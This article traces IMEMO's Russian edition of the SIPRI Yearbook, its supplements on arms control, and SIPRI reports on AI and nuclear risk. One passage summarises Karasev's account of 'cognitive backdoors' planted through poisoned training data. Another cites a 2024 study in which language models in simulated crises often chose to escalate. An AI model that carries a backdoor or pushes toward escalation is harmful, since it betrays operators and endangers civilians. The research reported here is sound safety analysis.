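# IMEMO's Russian edition of the SIPRI Yearbook and its relations with SIPRI

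## The two institutes and how the Russian edition was made

The *SIPRI Yearbook* is an annual reference book on armaments, disarmament and international security. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) writes it, and Oxford University Press publishes it in English. For about three decades a Moscow institute, the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), translated the book into Russian with SIPRI's agreement and added a supplement by its own authors to the volume. SIPRI lists a Russian edition for every Yearbook from 1993 to 2021.

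SIPRI was founded in 1966. It describes itself as an independent international institute that works from open sources, and it publishes data and analysis on conflict, arms and arms control. The Swedish Government appoints members from several countries to SIPRI's Governing Board, which decides important matters. Each Yearbook covers the year before the one in its title. The 2018 volume, the 49th, had 32 authors and ten chapters, on subjects including wars, peace operations, military spending, the arms trade, the arsenals of the nine nuclear-armed states and the treaties meant to restrain them.

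IMEMO is ten years older than SIPRI and belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences. It is named after Yevgeny Primakov, a former director who later became Russia's prime minister. According to the profile of IMEMO in SIPRI's *Ежегодник СИПРИ 2018* (2019), the Russian edition of the 2018 volume, the institute had more than 300 researchers and more than twenty departments, and dealt actively with Russian state bodies and large state and private companies. One of those departments, the Center for International Security, headed by the arms control specialist Alexey Arbatov, prepared the Russian edition.

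Much of the two institutes' writing concerns strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. Arbatov traces the agreed definition to a joint US-Soviet statement of June 1990, which referred to "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike". In IMEMO's *Russia* (2018), the English version of one of the supplements, he explains that the idea had three practical parts: keeping missile defences from weakening the other side's ability to retaliate, putting fewer warheads on each missile, and favouring weapons that can survive an attack. Neither side gains by striking first if it cannot much reduce the retaliation it would suffer.

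### How it began

The project came out of the end of the Cold War. Vladimir Baranovsky, one of its founders, recalled at a launch in Moscow in September 2016 that new ideas about security cooperation had needed encouragement then. According to IMEMO's *Outline of remarks at the presentation* (2016), he gave much of the credit for the concept to Adam Daniel Rotfeld, the Polish scholar who headed SIPRI for ten years from the early 1990s. Alexander Dynkin, then IMEMO's director, said the project started in 1993, as Arbatov had at the previous autumn's launch (SIPRI 2015).

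The two institutes also counted from 1993 when they celebrated 25 years of translation at a conference in Moscow. *The landscape of arms control*, SIPRI's series of interviews filmed there, dates the conference to October 2018. IMEMO presented the Russian edition of the 2017 Yearbook, the twenty-fifth volume in SIPRI's list. SIPRI reported that more than 100 people came from government bodies, embassies, research institutes and the press. SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, and his colleagues Sibylle Bauer and Petr Topychkanov spoke. Most of the Russian experts SIPRI interviewed were pessimistic about arms control and asked governments to start by keeping the treaties they already had.

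The Moscow publishing house Nauka may well have published the first volume, that of 1993, but neither institute's list confirms it. The earliest Russian edition in the bibliography that accompanies IMEMO's catalogue entry for its *Russia* (2010) is the 1996 Yearbook, which Nauka published in 1997. Nauka is also named on the editions of 1999, 2002, 2003 and 2006. IMEMO's own imprint is on the 2007 Yearbook, issued in 2008, and on later editions.

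The library catalogue line in the 2018 edition conflicts with this record by treating the Russian Yearbook as an IMEMO publication that began in 1998. Nauka's 1997 volume shows that the translation began earlier, and Nauka was still the publisher in 2007. The year 1993 has much better support as the starting date, although the 1993 Yearbook may not have reached Russian readers until 1994, since later editions usually carried an imprint one year after the Yearbook's own date.

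### From the English text to the Moscow launch

Work in Moscow started from the finished English book. Eleven people translated the 2018 edition, several of them researchers in the field. Konstantin Bogdanov, Pavel Karasev and Sergey Tselitsky each translated part of the Yearbook, helped edit the Russian text and wrote for the supplement. Subject knowledge mattered because the book uses many specialist terms, and its front matter includes several pages of Russian abbreviations for treaties, missile types and international bodies.

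A six-member editorial board oversaw the Russian text. Dynkin, by then IMEMO's president, sat on it with Arbatov, Baranovsky and Igor Ivanov, a former foreign minister who headed the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow foreign-policy organisation. The other two members, scientific editor Sergey Oznobishchev and coordinator Marianna Evtodieva, did much of the daily work. IMEMO staff then typeset the pages.

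The board's other task was the Special Supplement, a set of chapters by IMEMO researchers and guest authors on subjects the Russian side chose. In the 2018 edition it fills roughly the last hundred of 752 pages. Dynkin wrote in 2018 that the Russian edition had included a supplement from the outset. The separate English version began later, with IMEMO's *Russia* (2001). Baranovsky and Alexander Kalyadin edited this first volume, which gathered the supplements to the Yearbooks of 1997 to 2000. SIPRI distributed the English volumes outside Russia.

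The Russian edition of the 2017 Yearbook included three chapters on security and development only as short overviews, according to *Inconvenient questions for international security. Russian version of the SIPRI Yearbook*, an article on the defence news site Military Review. The 2018 edition seems to include every chapter in full, since its table of contents lists all the sections of each one.

Printed copies went to the people IMEMO most wanted to reach, and Dynkin said in 2016 that ministries and agencies asked for extra copies of every issue. Everyone else could download the book. SIPRI's list links to free PDFs of every Russian edition from the 2011 edition onward. In the autumn of 2019, the full 2018 edition was already free in Russian, while SIPRI offered its English Yearbooks free only up to the 2017 edition and referred buyers of later ones to Oxford University Press.

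The last step was a launch at IMEMO, usually with speeches by Arbatov and Dynkin and a discussion among Moscow specialists. The Interfax news agency's *Moscow Hosts Presentation of Sweden's SIPRI Yearbook* reports on an early launch, for the 30th Yearbook (1999), at which Rotfeld spoke. Guests came from the military as well as academia, and in 2016 the speakers from the floor included a department head from a Defence Ministry military academy and a retired colonel-general, Viktor Yesin. The event moved online because of the pandemic. SIPRI reported that IMEMO broadcast the launch of the 2019 edition from Moscow and that the 2020 edition also had an online launch.

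### Who paid, and why translate at all

The best-documented funder is Switzerland's defence ministry, the Federal Department of Defence, Civil Protection and Sport. Arbatov thanked it in 2015 for its "continuing support", Dynkin thanked it in 2016 for many years of support, and the title page of the 2018 edition credits its assistance. SIPRI also names the ministry as a supporter of Yearbook translations in general. It is unclear when the Swiss funding began. The acknowledgements give no starting date or sum, and the two institutes' anniversary accounts do not name anyone who paid for the volumes of the 1990s.

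Around 2012, almost twenty years after the translation began, the Russian International Affairs Council listed it and the supplement among its own projects. This suggests some form of sponsorship, and the Council's president sat on the editorial board of the 2018 edition. But the Council did not specify its contribution in its project description, and the title page of the 2018 edition credits only the Swiss ministry with outside help.

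The Council wrote more bluntly in its project description, Russian International Affairs Council's *SIPRI Yearbook*, that the work was needed because the command of English in Russia's "military-political milieu" was not good enough for a thorough reading of so specialised a book. It offered no survey or test results, so this is the judgement of an insider organisation with a project to justify. The claim is somewhat more credible because it is unflattering to Russian officials and officers and the Council was led by a former foreign minister. The ministries' requests for extra copies are also consistent with it. At the launch of the 2016 edition, Dynkin, president of the institute that published it, called the Russian Yearbook "the bible of the country's expert community", as SIPRI (2017) reported.

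### The 2018 edition and the price of waiting

The English text of the 2018 Yearbook covers events of 2017. Smith signed its preface in June 2018, and SIPRI launched the book that month. Dynkin signed the preface to the Russian edition in July 2019, and the volume is dated 2019. According to SIPRI, 80 representatives of ministries, embassies, research institutes and the media attended the Moscow launch on 17 October 2019. Readers who depended on the Russian text therefore waited about sixteen months longer than readers of English, and by then even the most recent events in the main chapters were more than 21 months old.

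That was normal for the period. The table lists the launches that can be dated and how long after the end of the year covered by the book each one took place.

| Yearbook | Year it covers | Russian launch | Months since the end of that year (approx.) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1998 | 29 May 2000 | 17 | Interfax |
| 2014 | 2013 | 24 September 2015 | 21 | SIPRI |
| 2016 | 2015 | 3 October 2017 | 21 | SIPRI |
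| 2017 | 2016 | October 2018 | 22 | SIPRI |
| 2018 | 2017 | 17 October 2019 | 21 | SIPRI |
| 2019 | 2018 | 29 October 2020 | 22 | SIPRI |
| 2020 | 2019 | 23 November 2021 | 23 | SIPRI |

The wait could leave the Russian edition well behind events. The 2014 edition, which covered 2013, came out in Moscow a year and a half after Russia annexed Crimea. The next English Yearbook was already out by then, and in his speech at the launch Baranovsky passed on its darker warning about a return to power politics in Europe. Military Review's writer complained of a similar delay with the 2017 edition, because people who preferred to read in Russian got SIPRI's assessment of 2016 only at the end of 2018. The writer saw some use in the delay, since readers could check the Yearbook's forecasts against later events.

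Two things reduced the effect of the delay. SIPRI releases its main figures on arms transfers, military spending, nuclear stockpiles and the arms industry before each Yearbook, and it offered a free summary of the 2018 volume in ten languages, so only the full analysis came late. The supplement was also much more current than the rest of the book. The English version of the 2018 supplement, IMEMO's *Russia* (2019), gives 1 June 2019 as the cut-off for its data. On Iran, SIPRI's chapter describes how the 2015 nuclear agreement was working in 2017, while a supplement chapter in the same volume covers the American withdrawal from it in 2018.

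### Vladimir Baranovsky

Vladimir Baranovsky had a place in both institutes for most of this history. He led a research project on Russia's security agenda from 1992 to 1996, according to his SIPRI staff profile, *Dr Vladimir Baranovsky*. He was therefore leading SIPRI's work on Russia the year the Russian edition began, and both institutes later called him one of the edition's founders.

He later held senior posts at IMEMO and kept his ties to SIPRI. When he opened the press conference for the Russian edition of the 2012 Yearbook, SIPRI introduced him as IMEMO's deputy director and a member of its own Governing Board. The opening pages of the 2018 edition list him on the Russian editorial board and as the only Russian among the eight people on SIPRI's board. He also shared overall supervision of the project with Arbatov and Oznobishchev.

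Baranovsky's seat on SIPRI's Governing Board gave SIPRI a member who knew at first hand how its text was handled in Moscow, and gave IMEMO a colleague with a say in SIPRI's decisions. It also meant that senior-level contact between the institutes depended heavily on one scholar, whose career had started well before the project. He has since left the board, and SIPRI now lists him as a Distinguished Associate Fellow.

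## What IMEMO's supplements contained

Publishers in other countries also translated the Yearbook, but according to IMEMO only the Russian edition had a supplement. Sergey Oznobishchev, the scientific editor, said at the 2015 launch that the supplement's chapters enlarged "the range of opinions and views" in the book (SIPRI 2015).

IMEMO published the English version to inform foreign specialists about its research, especially readers of the English Yearbook who were curious about similar work from Russia. Those readers already had SIPRI's chapters, so IMEMO translated only its own and issued them as a slim separate book, *Russia: Arms Control, Disarmament and International Security*. Alexander Kalyadin and Alexey Arbatov edited the volumes published around 2010. Oznobishchev had replaced Kalyadin by the 2014 edition.

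IMEMO also had its own Russian-language yearbook, *Разоружение и безопасность* ("Disarmament and Security"), separate from its supplements to the SIPRI Yearbook. The two series are easy to confuse because Arbatov edited both.

### The 2009 and 2015 volumes

Each supplement has the same year as the Yearbook it accompanied but covers more recent events. The 2009 volume began with nuclear arms control. It covered the lessons of the 1991 START treaty for further deep cuts, ways to limit weapons in space, and how governments could better enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The regional chapters dealt with the conflict in Afghanistan, the risks posed by a nuclear-armed Pakistan, and European security. IMEMO's abstract called reform of European security "long-needed" and linked it to Russia's initiative for a new Euro-Atlantic security architecture. The word "long-needed" accepts the Russian government's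 premise that reform was necessary, although an abstract has little room for objections.

Petr Topychkanov wrote about the role of nuclear weapons in South Asia for the 2012 supplement, which SIPRI hosts on its website. In the 2019 volume, Konstantin Bogdanov and Alexey Kupriyanov examined how "Cold Start", an Indian plan for a rapid conventional attack, had affected Pakistan's nuclear strategy.

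By the time of the 2015 volume, Russia had annexed Crimea and sent its air force to Syria, and much of the content concerned Russia's own conduct. IMEMO listed subjects including US-Russian cooperation on Syria, the nuclear agreement with Iran, NATO-Russian relations, peacekeeping operations in Ukraine and Russia's defence budget. "Cooperation" and "peacekeeping" both refer to ways of ending a conflict, and neither term identifies Russia as a party to one. The defence budget was a less comfortable subject for a Russian state institute, but useful to foreigners who otherwise depended on outside estimates. More than 60 people attended the Moscow presentation, according to SIPRI (2016).

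### Arbatov on strategic arms control

The 2019 supplement has ten chapters in 175 pages, with data up to 1 June 2020. Arbatov's chapter is about New START, the 2010 treaty that limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and was due to expire in February 2021. The Trump administration wanted China to join as a condition of extending the treaty. Arbatov thought this would backfire because the treaty's ceilings would give China legal cover to increase its missiles about fivefold and its warheads tenfold. He estimated that China had about 150 strategic missiles and slightly more warheads.

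He proposed extending the treaty between the two existing parties and using the time to negotiate a successor. He thought deep cuts could wait and suggested only a symbolic reduction, to 600 delivery vehicles and 1,400 warheads. He cared much more about which weapons the new treaty would count. These included several of Russia's newest: the Avangard hypersonic glider, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater drone. Under a common ceiling, a country would have to give up a proven ballistic missile for each such weapon it deployed, which would keep their numbers down without a separate limit.

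Arbatov also wanted to update the 1990 definition of strategic stability. In his version, a stable relationship removes the incentives for "any use of nuclear weapons", not only for a massive first strike. He had in mind the newer dangers that precise conventional missiles can threaten nuclear forces and that a state might use a few nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war.

He discusses AI at one point in his chapter. He argued that the treaty should cover long-range unmanned weapons according to their type and tested range, regardless of what guides them. An inspector can check a drone's range much more easily than its software. He left most other drones with AI to future negotiations.

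### Karasev on military AI

Pavel Karasev, a senior researcher at IMEMO, wrote the supplement's chapter on the military use of AI. In a journal article from the same period on cyber threats and strategic stability, Karasev (2020) noted that many experts wanted AI included in thinking about the nuclear balance. His chapter is broader, covering in turn the technology, its military uses and government policy.

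Karasev began by distinguishing "weak" AI, which imitates certain patterns of thought to perform a strictly defined task, from "strong" AI, which would be comparable to the human brain. He wrote that all practical systems in 2020 were weak. That description no longer fits the general-purpose systems of 2026. His list of technical threats remains more accurate because most of the threats follow from how neural networks learn.

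A neural network learns from examples that specialists have labelled, such as images marked as containing an object or not. An attacker who adds bad examples to this training data can create what Karasev called a "cognitive backdoor", an abnormal response that only certain inputs trigger. An attacker can also break into the surrounding computer system and feed the trained network specially prepared data. Karasev expected existing cyber defences to be insufficient against such attacks. He also worried about accidents, because tiny changes to an image can completely alter what a network recognises, and developers cannot test a weapon in every condition it might encounter.

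He also argued that compliance would be hard to verify. Even specialists often cannot tell why a deep network reached a decision, so nobody could confirm that a weapon had learned a rule such as proportionality, the requirement in the laws of war that harm to civilians not be excessive. This is a problem for arms control, which has traditionally relied on counting and inspecting objects.

According to Karasev, a machine on the battlefield does not tire or panic and reacts faster than a human operator, but it makes its own errors in gathering and interpreting data. It is unclear who is responsible for those errors, and terrorists or rebels might seize control of the weapon. He also feared that killing would become easier for people who never see their victims. He thought that requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would probably not solve this if that person only issues a command.

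In a short passage on nuclear weapons, Karasev wrote that no country had yet shown that AI made its nuclear command systems more effective, so any judgement about stability could only be hypothetical. He then described several ways AI might affect stability.

Early warning offers the clearest benefit. A state that plans to launch on warning would fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive, so its leaders may have only minutes to decide. Software that analyses sensor data quickly could help them understand what is happening and reduce the risk of reacting to a false alarm. But better awareness could also let a state find and target its rival's previously hidden missiles, which would give it more reason to strike first.

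Missile defence raises a similar difficulty. If AI improves the defences of the side under attack, more of its retaliatory weapons survive, but if it improves the attacker's defences, retaliation does less damage. Karasev treated these as separate cases, but governments can seldom tell them apart, because a rival's interceptors could serve either purpose.

The worst case Karasev named was a command system with too much autonomy, a so-called "dead hand", in which a technical error could start a nuclear exchange. The nickname usually refers to Perimetr, a Soviet system built to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. Karasev did not mention Perimetr or any other Russian nuclear system, but he cited American auditors who had found critical cyber vulnerabilities in almost all the major US weapons programmes tested between 2012 and 2017.

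His proposals are less detailed than his list of threats. He asked governments to choose a level of autonomy that was sufficient but safe for each use, and said that automating nuclear deterrence needed special study. He also suggested that Russia and the United States might one day reach a bilateral agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

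Karasev based this hope on papers that Russia and the United States had submitted to a UN expert group in spring 2019. Both governments considered existing humanitarian law adequate and expected that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. China, by contrast, wanted a binding treaty on fully autonomous weapons. Karasev concluded that a special multilateral treaty was unlikely in the near future and that the overlap between the Russian and US positions was more promising. But as he acknowledged, the two governments mainly agreed that they needed no new agreement, which makes the overlap a weak foundation for a treaty.

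Arbatov's chapter makes a more practical proposal on the nuclear side, that Russia and the United States promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's strategic information and command systems, even though neither could verify the promise. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* is dated June 2020, just as the supplement's data closed, so Karasev probably wrote without it.

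### China's arsenal, by SIPRI's count and IMEMO's

The supplement in IMEMO's 2020 volume opens with Vasily Kashin and Alexander Lukin of Moscow's HSE University, who thought the Chinese build-up that Arbatov had warned about licensing a year earlier was already under way. They described China's position as "convenient". Beijing promises never to use nuclear weapons first and refuses to join arms control talks until Russia and the United States have reduced their arsenals to a relatively low level. In the meantime it does not declare its own numbers, so it can build as much as it likes without telling anyone.

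Kashin and Lukin's explanation was that by 2035, if events went China's way, it might have overwhelming conventional superiority in the western Pacific and enough nuclear weapons to make escalation unacceptable to Washington. American allies in Asia would then have to seek terms with Beijing. Kashin and Lukin believed that China was probably aiming for this result without a war, and that it would avoid transparency until it got there.

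The chapter accepts SIPRI's estimate that China had 320 warheads in 2020 but differs from SIPRI on what can be inferred from it. Kashin and Lukin combined the estimate with an American forecast that China would double or quadruple its deployed warheads by 2030, and arrived at 1,200 to 1,300. They used the top of the forecast range, since doubling would give only 640.

They then wrote that such an arsenal would put China "on a par" with Russia and the United States at 1,550 deployed warheads each. The comparison is unsound because SIPRI's figure of 320 counts all China's warheads, while the treaty limit excludes those the two larger powers keep in storage. In the previous supplement Arbatov had used SIPRI's Yearbooks to calculate that Russia and the United States still held 91 per cent of a world total of about 14,000 warheads, or more than 6,000 each on average. By that count, even the highest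 forecast left China far behind, though the prediction of rapid growth may still be sound.

The 2020 volume also includes a chapter by Natalia Romashkina on the UN talks on information security, a subject the 2015 supplement had covered too. Other chapters are about the European Union's search for "strategic autonomy", the prospects for the Iran agreement under President Biden, and Turkish foreign policy.

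### How far to trust a state institute

Foreign readers had good reason to be careful with these books, since researchers at a state institute were often writing about their own government's policy. They tended to stay close to the government's position on who was to blame for the collapse of arms control. Arbatov called Russia's breaches of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles "alleged". Dmitry Trenin, who wrote the opening chapter of the 2019 volume, accused Washington of discarding arms control to gain military advantages over Russia and China.

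They wrote much more freely about what Russia should do next. Trenin called attempts to form a bloc of former Soviet states "pointless" and wrote that Russia would decline and eventually collapse unless its elite changed, which might require major political and social reform. Andrei Zagorski and Andrei Todorov noted that some Russian legislative initiatives had worried other Arctic states, and urged Moscow to make balanced choices in consultation with them. Arbatov suggested additional inspections in Europe to show that the disputed Russian missiles were the ones Moscow had displayed to foreign officers in 2019. IMEMO dedicated the 2019 Russian edition to Andrei Sakharov, the nuclear physicist who became the Soviet Union's best-known human rights campaigner.

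According to IMEMO's *On the SIPRI Yearbook*, the military commentator Ilya Kramnik valued the pairing of the two institutes because it gave readers a scientific basis for forming their own view. That seems fair for the proposals. A foreign negotiator could learn from Arbatov which new Russian weapons a well-connected Moscow specialist thought a treaty could cover, which SIPRI's data could not show. The supplements were less useful for judging who was responsible for a crisis, especially one involving Russia. IMEMO's description of the 2021 volume called the invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", the government's term.

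## Petr Topychkanov's SIPRI work on AI and nuclear risk

Petr Topychkanov is a Russian specialist in nuclear weapons and South Asia who has worked at both institutes. He edited a volume of essays for SIPRI on AI and nuclear risk in South Asia, and he and four co-authors wrote the 2020 report that completed the project.

### Career and affiliations

Topychkanov worked on regional nuclear politics before he turned to AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile of him, *Petr Topychkanov*, he took a doctorate in history at Moscow State University in 2009, knows Hindi and Urdu, and wrote early papers on South Asian nuclear weapons and Indian missile defence. He worked at the Carnegie Moscow Center, the American think tank's Russian branch, from 2006 to 2017. In 2009 he also became a senior researcher at IMEMO's Center for International Security, so he held both posts for about eight years.

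His SIPRI biography gives no starting date, but he was speaking for the institute by the anniversary conference in October 2018. In June 2020 he was a senior researcher in its programme on nuclear disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation, according to SIPRI's press release for the report, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*. He later became an associate senior researcher in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, according to the biography, which also mentions his IMEMO post.

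It is less certain that Topychkanov is still a SIPRI associate, because the biography has no date. SIPRI's web page for the 2020 report lists him as an associate in the present tense. Someone has updated that page since 2020, because it gives one co-author a newer title and describes another in the past tense. The directory entry *Topychkanov, Petr V* from PIR Center, a Russian nonproliferation institute, seems to date from May 2025 and gives both affiliations, but much of its wording matches SIPRI's and may have been copied.

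The latest dated evidence of Topychkanov's affiliation covers only IMEMO. The institute described him as a senior researcher in *Peter Topychkanov and Maria Khorolskaya in "New Results" program on RTVI TV* (2026), a notice about a broadcast on 6 February 2026, just after the New START treaty lapsed. He may still have been an associate of SIPRI at the time.

### The project and its four publications

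SIPRI's project on AI and nuclear weapons ran for two years with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a charitable foundation separate from the think tank where Topychkanov had worked. Its premise was that AI would affect nuclear risk differently from region to region. Much of the existing literature was Western and rather abstract, so SIPRI held workshops in Sweden on Euro-Atlantic relations, in China on East Asia and in Sri Lanka on South Asia. A further workshop in New York brought the regions together.

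A volume of essays accompanied each regional workshop. Vincent Boulanin, the project's lead author, edited the Euro-Atlantic volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019). Lora Saalman's East Asian volume followed in October 2019 and Topychkanov's South Asian one in April 2020. A footnote in the final report dates Topychkanov's volume to April 2019, but this must be a mistake, because the web address in the same footnote contains the 2020 date and SIPRI described the volume as forthcoming when it launched the first one in May 2019.

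Topychkanov also wrote a chapter for the first volume, "Autonomy in Russian nuclear forces". Russian leaders had indicated that they greatly valued keeping a human in charge of nuclear command, yet Russia was developing the nuclear-armed Poseidon drone, which would have to travel to its target without human control. The final report cites the chapter for both points, and SIPRI called the Russian case ambiguous.

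Boulanin, Saalman, Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson published the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, in June 2020. They took joint responsibility for it, so its arguments can't be attributed to Topychkanov in particular.

### Where machine learning could enter

The report is mainly about machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. It also covers autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input. Neither was wholly new to nuclear forces, which had relied on automation since the 1960s. Both superpowers wanted to be able to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, and automatic detection gave their leaders a little more time to decide.

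The Soviet Union went furthest with Perimetr, which it deployed in 1985. As SIPRI described it, the system checked whether someone had switched it on, whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and whether the communications link to the General Staff was dead. If all three were true, it would transfer the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, so a person still took the last step.

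SIPRI saw great promise for machine learning in early warning and surveillance. A drone could recognise an unusual movement of troops or weapons by itself, and software could search intelligence records for signs that a rival was preparing an attack. Autonomous vehicles could patrol underwater for months or enter areas too dangerous for a crew. These uses could give leaders a clearer picture when they had little time to decide, a benefit that Pavel Karasev also saw at IMEMO.

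The authors expected much less change in command and control. These systems were already highly automated, and engineers who wanted more automation could get it from conventional software with fixed, checkable rules. They considered machine learning too unpredictable and opaque for the job. It might still help defend the network against cyberattacks, and drones that can stay in the air for days could relay orders if satellites failed. Most experts opposed going further, although two American writers had called in August 2019 for a fully automated command system based on machine learning.

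In delivery systems, machine learning could help a missile or hypersonic glider navigate and resist jamming. An operator can also recall a drone, but not most missiles. But SIPRI thought range and endurance mattered more than autonomy in most such weapons. A ballistic missile already flies to its target without further instructions. Poseidon was an exception because nobody can steer a vehicle by remote control in deep water. Its reported range was 10,000 kilometres, at depths of up to 1,000 metres.

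### How fear of AI could raise the risk

A rival's AI can weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack, even if the AI does not yet work or never will. The problem is worse than with missiles because AI is mostly software, and a remotely piloted drone may look the same as an autonomous one.

Submarines were the most common example in the literature. States value missile submarines because they are hard to find, and some analysts feared that swarms of cheap autonomous vehicles would soon track them across the oceans. Naval specialists were very sceptical, since water muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. SIPRI accepted their objection for the open ocean but found that autonomous vehicles could still threaten the missile submarines of China, France, India and the United Kingdom. These countries have few such submarines, which must pass through predictable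 straits and channels where the vehicles could wait for them.

According to the report, a government that feared for its deterrent could race to acquire AI of its own, build more nuclear weapons, abandon a promise not to use them first, keep its arsenal at higher readiness or automate the decision to launch. Each response would make its rivals less secure in turn. SIPRI considered full automation unlikely in any major nuclear power, but noted that no formal agreement prohibited it.

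One danger of racing was that a state afraid of falling behind might install AI before testing it properly. Workshop participants discussed this with reference to 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not confirm or rule out the attack, but he reported a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

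Participants disagreed about how a modern Petrov would behave. Some expected officers to show automation bias, accepting a machine-learning system's output without checking it because the system would usually be better than its predecessors. A Russian expert replied that false alarms "actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert compare several independent systems before acting. Others doubted that every state could afford such precautions. The Russian expert's answer is reassuring about a single faulty sensor, but less so about a false alarm that an enemy has planted in several systems at once.

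### A lost drone near Murmansk

One workshop participant devised a scenario to show how escalation could happen unintentionally. At the start, Russian detection lines near Murmansk, a major naval base, pick up an unknown underwater object. Russian officers cannot quickly determine whether it is a submarine or an autonomous torpedo.

Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert as a precaution. American surveillance detects the change, and the United States raises its own alert level. Each government can now see the other preparing for war, and both have nuclear missiles they can launch within minutes.

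The object is in fact a surveillance drone that belongs to an American ally without nuclear weapons. The ally meant it to stay outside Russian waters, lost control of it and did not tell Washington. American officials could therefore truthfully deny knowing about it, but Moscow would have little reason to believe them.

Autonomy matters mainly at the start of this chain. It lets a state send a vehicle where it would hesitate to risk a crew and where it cannot keep in constant contact. After that, the danger comes from poor information, forces on alert and an ally's silence. SIPRI called the scenario a remote possibility. When China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, the incident ended much more calmly. China returned the drone after about a week, without serious damage to relations. But that drone was not near a Russian nuclear base, and both governments knew whose it was.

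### Why AI alone was an unlikely trigger

The authors found it hard to imagine AI by itself causing a nuclear war. In almost every path they examined, a political crisis or a conventional war had to come first. They thought a state would probably not put its weapons on higher alert out of fear of AI alone.

They also doubted that a government would strike first because software had predicted an attack. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so engineers have no record of modern nuclear attacks on which to train such software. They would have to rely on war games, which are simpler than real crises and contain their designers' assumptions about the enemy. A government would probably look for confirmation from spies or wait until its sensors detected a launch.

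Participants found it more plausible that a state losing a conventional war would turn to nuclear weapons. Its enemy's AI might have contributed to the defeat, but so would many other factors. For South Asia, the region Topychkanov's volume covers, the report cited February 2019, when India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory after a suicide attack in Kashmir, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear forces. This is only one case, and neither country yet had many armed drones.

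### What the report proposed

The report made four main recommendations. Governments, companies and researchers should learn more about the actual risks, and nuclear-armed states should be more open about their military AI. States should also work together on AI safety and on uses of AI that help arms control. Finally, they should agree on specific limits on AI in nuclear forces.

The openness was to come partly through confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of misunderstanding through steps such as exchanging information. SIPRI preferred these as a compromise between a state's own rules, which it can adopt quickly but drop just as quickly, and treaties, which may take decades to negotiate and end up requiring very little.

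SIPRI's technical advice was that states should keep early-warning systems separate from weapon-launch systems, with people as the only link between them. States should also test new software for its limits and train operators to recognise those limits. SIPRI did not think that having a human in the chain was enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly forces even though people were supervising them.

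AI might also help inspectors, for example by searching satellite images for signs of secret nuclear activity. But inspectors would need good training data, and AI's opacity, which Karasev saw as an obstacle to verifying weapons, could also lead governments to reject accusations based on its findings.

In the press release, Topychkanov warned against exaggerating the danger but added that "we also must not underestimate the risk of doing nothing". SIPRI quoted him as saying it was not too early to look for solutions, although discussion of the risks was still "new and speculative".

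Some of the report's technical forecasts now look wrong. Like Karasev's chapter, it covered only AI built for narrow tasks, and it described general-purpose AI as science fiction for the foreseeable future. It also predicted that the latest advances would take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities, but in 2024 and 2025 Ukraine used AI-guided drones against Russian strategic bombers and early-warning radars.

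### What SIPRI kept and changed by 2025

SIPRI returned to the subject with a background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh in September 2024 and three more publications in 2025. Fei Su and Lora Saalman, two of Topychkanov's co-authors, worked on some of these. Topychkanov is not an author of the two most detailed publications, but one cites his chapter on Russia as a source on Poseidon and the Petrov incident.

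That paper, SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, came out in June 2025. Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer kept the earlier account of strategic stability and still expected the main retaliatory forces of advanced nuclear powers to survive an attack in the near term. They mainly changed the emphasis. The 2020 report had included conventional weapons among several concerns, while the new paper is entirely about AI outside nuclear systems.

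Conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, bases and missiles. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that serves both could look like the start of an attack on a nuclear deterrent, whatever the attacker intended. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 made this concern more pressing by explicitly including drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead to nuclear use.

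Chernavskikh and Palayer also paid much more attention to decision-support systems, software that summarises information for commanders, predicts events or recommends actions. Such a system can influence a decision without controlling any weapon. The two researchers thought AI was good at calculating where a missile will land but much weaker at judging an opponent's intentions, which matter more in a nuclear crisis. A fluent answer in ordinary language may also lead an officer to overestimate how much information the answer is based on.

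They cited a 2024 study in which language models playing out fictional crises often chose to escalate. Those models are now well out of date, so the study is weak evidence of how current ones would behave, but the concern that commanders may trust language models too much does not depend on its result.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, an October 2025 report by Su, Wilfred Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh, discusses the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of which hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. The claim that AI guided these missiles comes from a Pakistani research centre and calls for some caution. The short warning time would have been a problem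 with or without AI, and it gives Pakistan a reason to want faster software.

### What "human control" means

By 2025 China, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States had all endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was progress on one of the 2020 report's central concerns, but the five had not agreed on what human control required. Some people take it to mean that a person must approve each action, while others think it is enough for a person to supervise the system and be able to step in.

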